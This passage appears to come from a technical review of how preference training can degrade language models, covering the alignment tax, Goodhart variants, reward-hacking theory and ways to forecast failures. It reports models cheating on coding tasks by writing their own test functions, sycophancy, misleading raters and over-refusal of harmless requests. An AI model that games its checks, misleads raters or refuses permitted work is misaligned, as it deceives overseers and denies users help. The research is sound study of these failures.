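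In the theorem, each response has a score on several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a purpose is a set of weights on those criteria. The developer trains for one purpose, but another may apply when someone uses the model. If each purpose has a single best response and the two differ, then beyond some optimisation strength β the trained model does worse on average than a system that keeps the base policy, learns which purpose applies and picks the best available response. Gans proves this from the training formula. As β grows, the model gives the best response for the original purpose almost every time, so it loses a fixed amount whenever the other purpose applies.

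Suppose a base policy answers half of medical questions in plain language and half in technical language. A plain answer is worth 0.9 to a patient and 0.2 to a doctor, while a technical one is worth 0.3 to a patient and 0.9 to a doctor. The developer then trains the policy strongly to suit patients.

| Share of doctors among users | Base policy, no selection | Trained for patients | Base policy, best answer selected |
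|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.590 | 0.760 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.550 | 0.900 |

The theorem is about the gap between the last two columns, which appears as soon as any doctors use the model. Training makes the model worse than its base policy only when more than about 46 per cent of users are doctors. If the prompts identified who was asking, the model could learn both kinds of answer and the conflict would disappear.

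Selecting a response afterwards may be impractical, and Gans says training is the better choice in that case. The theorem's ideal system always finds the best response, but a real one has to keep drawing samples until a good response appears. If the base policy gives the desired answer half the time, four draws will include it 94 per cent of the time. If it gives that answer once in 1,000 tries, it needs about 3,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of producing it. Selection also requires a scorer that knows the current purpose and a model that can still produce the alternatives, which mode collapse can remove. Where selection is impractical and the purpose may change, Gans recommends training more lightly.

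### The alignment tax

Preference training can also weaken abilities that raters never judged, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Askell and colleagues warned of this tax in 2021, and that InstructGPT provided evidence of it a year later, when its scores fell on the reading test SQuAD and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax depended on model size. Their small models lost ability after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on standard tests when given no worked examples.

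Later results do not support a general rule that large or modern models avoid the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

| | Before training | Full dataset | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Average of five ability tests | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 |
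| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 |

The random subset produced 84 per cent of the full dataset's alignment gain with 39 per cent of its average loss. Much of the loss therefore came from training past the point where the data still helped. In programming, however, the subset caused a larger loss than the full dataset.

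The loss also varies between models under the same treatment. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two models at increasing strengths of alignment. GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.2 to 65.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 57.0 to 54.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, by about 5 and 7 points.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small amounts of safety data improve refusals with little loss of ability, but that too much makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. If raters only compare replies to dangerous requests, the model gets no feedback on which requests it should answer.

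### Trustworthiness that nobody rated

General preference data may not even improve the qualities that people expect from an aligned model. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Pythia models (an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) on HH-RLHF and tested five such qualities. These are the results for the largest model.

| Measure | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO |
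|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on toxic prompts (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Agrees with stereotypes | 37.5% | 86.0% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Fails to call a wrong act wrong | 37.8% | 21.1% | 20.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct on TruthfulQA | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |
| Reveals private information | 91.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.1% |

PPO made the model more toxic, more biased and less truthful, but better at recognising wrong acts. The changes in bias and ethics may have the same cause. In the bias test, the model counted as biased if it said "yes" to a stereotype. In the ethics test, it had to judge whether an act was against human morality, and "yes" was always correct because every act was. A model that had learned to say "yes" more often would therefore score as both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree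 with users' claims, which fits the bias result. It does not explain the results for DPO, which raised agreement with stereotypes but made the model worse at recognising wrong acts.

Most of the loss of truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning rather than the preference stage. Fine-tuning alone accounts for 12.3 of the 13.7 points that separate the PPO model from the original. The test may also have measured more than truthfulness. It offered about five options per question, so guessing would score about 20 per cent, yet the 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 36.8 to 10.2 per cent after PPO. A score that far below chance suggests that the model had partly lost the ability to answer in the required format.

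## Does any single account predict when feedback will hurt?

Before starting preference training, a developer would like to know whether the model will get worse, in what way and by how much. A general account should therefore predict the direction and rough size of the change from quantities measurable beforehand, and cover more than one kind of failure. Most accounts that aim to be this general concern any AI system that optimises an imperfect objective, including those trained on human feedback.

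### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its link to the goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus random error, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above the mean then has an expected quality only two points above the mean. The score exaggerates the improvement, but choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, so this effect alone cannot leave a model worse than its base policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics provides a correction, which in this example is to halve the score's distance from the mean.

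In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than its makers designed it for. This kind is harder to foresee because the relationship can appear to hold in every case observed so far.

Causal Goodhart occurs when training optimizes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training produces longer answers that are no more informative. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims, as in the story of people breeding cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

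The classification helps a developer think of things to check, but it offers no measurement that would predict which kind of failure to expect. Gao and colleagues expected causal and regressional effects to look alike in their experiments, so even a full curve of quality against optimisation would not distinguish them. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their scaling laws may break down for models that can manipulate the reward.

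### When the reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit something people care about. In the paper's model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI system's objective depends on only some of these attributes, and as the system increases those, it takes resources from the rest.

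One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four cannot total more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative starting values.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Utility |
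|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility is highest when putting a little more of the shared resource into any of the four attributes would add the same amount of utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call that amount an attribute's sensitivity. They prove that optimizing an objective made of the most sensitive attributes increases utility for small changes, provided the system wastes nothing. People can therefore keep increasing utility if they revise the objective as the sensitivities change.

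The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which every incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. Too large a change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example, the loss stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

Preference training resembles the paper's model when raters never judge something that matters, such as the abilities lost to the alignment tax. But a language model has no fixed resource to divide between good qualities, so training can make answers both more polite and more accurate. Developers also usually stop training long before the limit that the theorem describes. The paper contains proofs but no experiments with trained models.

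*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's 2026 objection that an objective can respond to every attribute and still be too simple. That describes most reward models better. The paper also analyses objectives that give the right value to nearly every state of the world. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash.

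Theorems show that if people regard no state as perfect, an error about a single state can be enough for strong optimisation to bring about the worst outcome. If people regard 30 per cent of states as perfect, the objective must be wrong about more than 30 per cent of states for this to happen, because the scale stops at 1 and nothing can outscore a perfect state. Learned rewards have no such limit, so this protection does not apply to them. The theorems also do not give the probability that training would produce an error that leads to the worst outcome.

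### Rewards that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the average of one while lowering the average of the other. It proves that, when every possible policy is allowed, this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same average.

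The condition is so strict that a reward model can fail it even when it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. One policy always gives the middle answer, while another gives the best answer 40 per cent of the time and the worst 60 per cent. Switching from the second policy to the first raises average reward from 0.8 to 1 but lowers average utility from 1.2 to 1, so the reward is hackable.

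Yet this reward would do no harm in ideal preference training. It increases with quality, so training with the formula never makes the switch that causes the reward to count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Since almost every learned reward is hackable by their definition, a developer cannot use the label to tell which ones will cause trouble.

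Someone choosing among a few finished models is in a better position. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward differs from the true one, still distinguishes between policies, and never reverses the true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's condition, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation. Along a line, average reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat, so a second reward can only repeat the true order, reverse it or rate all the policies equally.

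### A bound based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures harm against the base policy, which is closer to the developer's question. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

Write ρ for the correlation, and σ_u and σ_r for the standard deviations of utility and reward, all under the base policy. Their theorem is

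(gain in u)/σ_u ≥ (1/ρ)·[(gain in r)/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

Here χ² equals C − 1, where C is the coverage coefficient, the average of π/π0 over the new policy's responses.

The proof for a single prompt starts by rescaling u and r so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π0. Then r = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·e, where e has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with u. The new policy's average of e equals Cov0(e, π/π0), which is at most √χ² because √χ² is the standard deviation of π/π0. Averaging the equation for r under the new policy and rearranging gives the bound.

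In the earlier three-answer example, with its rare but impressive bad answer, ρ is 0.48. At β = 0.5, the bound guarantees that average utility rises by at least 0.041, and it rises by 0.050. At β = 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.017, and average utility falls by 0.017. The bound gives both a direction and a size, so among the general accounts this one comes closest to the standard.

The difficulty is estimating ρ. A small sample of that base policy's answers can easily miss the impressive one. If it does, the estimate of ρ will be 1 and the term that limits optimisation will vanish.

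Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this theory in five environments. In a traffic simulator that rewarded average speed, autonomous cars learned to block motorway on-ramps so that the other traffic could flow. In the RLHF test, which treated a larger reward model's score as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty gave 16.81 and with a χ² penalty 16.94, each at the strength that produced the highest true reward. These results show that a penalty can prevent the damage, but not that the bound could have been used to choose its strength beforehand.

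For tasks with many steps, the divergence has to compare how often two policies reach each situation as well as what they do there. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For single replies from a chatbot, the two comparisons are equivalent.

### Broader frameworks

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the widest framework, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. An evaluator compresses many aspects of quality into one score, so very different responses can get the same score. Strong training finds easy ways to get high scores. The evaluator and the model may develop the same blind spots as developers update the evaluator. The paper sorts exploits by their target: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, biases of the evaluator,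 and the tools and test files around a task.

If a valid proof and a fabricated one earn the same reward, the ideal training formula keeps them in their original proportions, so equal scores alone do not make the worse response more common. The hypothesis therefore also requires that shortcuts be easier for a real network to find. That is plausible, but the hypothesis does not include a way to measure compression or a threshold at which optimisation becomes harmful.

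Raheja and Pochhi describe their classification of training methods as predictive. They attribute excessive length to a biased reward combined with too weak a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the base policy. They attribute falling probabilities for preferred responses to the limits of fixed datasets. They also attribute mode collapse to KL penalties that are too strong, but this is backwards, since a theorem in their own survey shows that the policy collapses onto one response when there is no penalty.

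### What each account predicts

The table compares these accounts with the covariance condition, the tail conditions and the data-and-budget law. A forecast counts only if it was made without outputs from the optimised model.

| Failure | Accounts that give a direction | What the developer must measure | Forecast before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Covariance condition | Rewards for agreeing and correcting answers to the same prompt | Direction only, for best-of-N |
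| Misleading raters | Covariance condition; omitted attributes, if raters cannot see part of the work | Correctness of the answers that raters approve | No |
| Overconfidence | Covariance condition, for stated confidence; training formula, for answer probabilities | Rewards for confident and hesitant wording; accuracy | Direction only, for stated confidence |
| Lost variety | Entropy formula | Spread of rewards, and their relation to base probability | No |
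| Over-optimisation | Covariance and tail conditions; correlation bound; data-and-budget law, for the height of the peak | True utility of the highest-scoring responses; number of comparisons | Direction and size, for best-of-N against a gold reward model |
| Disagreement | Covariance condition, with average utility as u | How much each group gains or loses, beyond which response it picks | No |

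Extremal Goodhart, unhackability and compression could describe almost any row, but they give no way to tell in advance whether the failure will occur.

Existing forecasts are modest. The reward tilts that Shapira and colleagues measured predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Leng and colleagues' tests of reward models pointed to the later rise in stated confidence, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve held at much larger values of N. Only the rise in stated confidence involved training a network, and the results of training are harder to predict than those of best-of-N.

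Over-optimisation remains common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a preference reward model to train models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The scores from the reward model rose continuously, but the trained models' results on external benchmarks eventually declined.

### What the covariance condition leaves out

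The covariance condition appears in most rows because it is exact for the average of anything an observer can record about a single response. Calibration and variety are properties of the whole distribution of responses, so the condition alone is not enough to predict them.

Take stated confidence first. Let c be the confidence in a response, let u be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let I_b be 1 when c falls in group b and 0 otherwise. Then

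ECE = Σ_b |E[(c − u)·I_b]|

Each average inside the absolute value bars is over single responses, so the identity gives its change. But because of the absolute value, the effect on ECE depends on where the model started. The same rise in confidence improves calibration if the model was underconfident and worsens it if the model was overconfident. The problem is harder when confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, because that probability changes with the policy and no fixed g can represent it.

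Repetition is a fact about two responses. Let g(y1,y2) be 1 if two answers to a prompt match and 0 otherwise, or let it be the distance between their meanings. The chance that the trained policy draws a given pair is the base policy's chance multiplied by exp(βr1 + βr2)/Z², so

change in average g = Cov0(g, exp(βr1 + βr2)) / Z²

with the covariance taken over pairs of answers. For two equally common poems whose rewards differ by 0.1, the chance that two draws match rises from 50 to 61 per cent at β = 10. No feature of either poem alone would show this.

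A developer can calculate these extra terms, but the true utilities that go into them are much harder to get. In principle, someone could label base responses for quality, reweight them by exp(βr) and estimate the trained model's average quality. However, n reweighted responses carry only roughly as much information as n/C responses from the trained policy. In the three-answer example at β = 2, C is 13.8, so 1,000 labeled base responses are about as informative as 72 from the trained policy.

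In the earlier example, the base policy gives a worthless answer once in 10,000 draws, so a sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing it entirely. If the sample misses it, reweighting the other answers at β = 20 would forecast an average quality of 0.60, when the true figure is 0.38. The identity is exact in both cases, but it can be used to forecast only when someone can measure true utility on the responses that the trained model will favour.

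Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Even a perfectly specified objective leaves errors, because the model cannot represent every policy, the data are finite and training stops short of the optimum. A misspecified objective adds more. They argue that without a mathematical description of the gap between the intended objective and what the model learns, developers cannot tell a harmless error from one that strong optimisation will turn into a disaster. This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on theory alone, but developers can also use experiments to find a breaking point.

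### A forecast from smaller runs

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast when models would start to cheat on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. The reward came from a program. In one version of the tasks, a model could write its own copy of the function meant to test its code. Deng and colleagues defined the start of cheating as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses cheated.

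The simulator tracks the probability of a correct, cheating or other response to each prompt. From ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it learned how rewarding a response to one prompt changed behaviour on the others. It then forecast the onset of cheating for eight training plans on a model with 4 billion parameters, using only that model's responses from before training. Its forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67.

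The initial rate of cheating was not enough to predict when cheating would take hold, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. The order of the training problems strongly affected the timing. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orders, and in real runs cheating began 96.6 per cent later on average with these than with four standard orders.

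The method meets the standard for this one failure, except that it needs earlier runs. It worked because a detector could label every response and because runs that used less compute had already shown the failure. With human feedback, the detector would have to recognise bad answers that the raters themselves approved.

### Checks before a training run

A developer can still learn a good deal before committing to a full run. The order below puts the cheaper checks first.

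1. List the behaviours that matter, including those raters cannot see, and have people with more time and information than the raters judge a sample of responses. Nobody can list every problem. Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for unwanted patterns while training was under way, and some of these patterns had spread even to the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

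2. Draw many base responses to each prompt, score them, and reweight them by exp(βr) at the planned strength. This gives a forecast for each listed behaviour and, with pairs of responses, for variety. If n/C is small, the forecast means little. It also treats every prompt separately, so it would have missed the general habit of trusting suggestions that Soubki and colleagues found in their arithmetic experiment.

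3. Run best-of-N with a large N and have experts judge the winners. This brings up overrated responses that ordinary sampling seldom produces, and falling quality as N grows is a direct warning. Steady quality is weaker evidence, because training can reach responses that no affordable N would produce. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that testing before deployment can be blind to failures of this sort.

4. Compare those winners with the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises that the comparisons should cover the responses a model is likely to give after optimisation. If the winners are much longer than anything in the data, or in an unfamiliar style, the reward model is guessing. Good coverage offers no protection against a bias that the raters share.

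5. Break the results down by type of user, and ask some users how much a response helped them as well as which one they preferred. Averages can hide a large loss to a small group. So can this check, if the developer never thought to define the group, and it cannot anticipate a purpose that arises after training.

6. Write down the forecast, then do a short trial run on a smaller model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends tracking the KL divergence, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, the reward model's accuracy and calibration on new comparisons, and examples with extreme rewards. If the trial contradicts the forecast, the developer has found out cheaply. If it agrees, the full-sized model may still behave differently, since a KL divergence that is safe at one size can be harmful at another.
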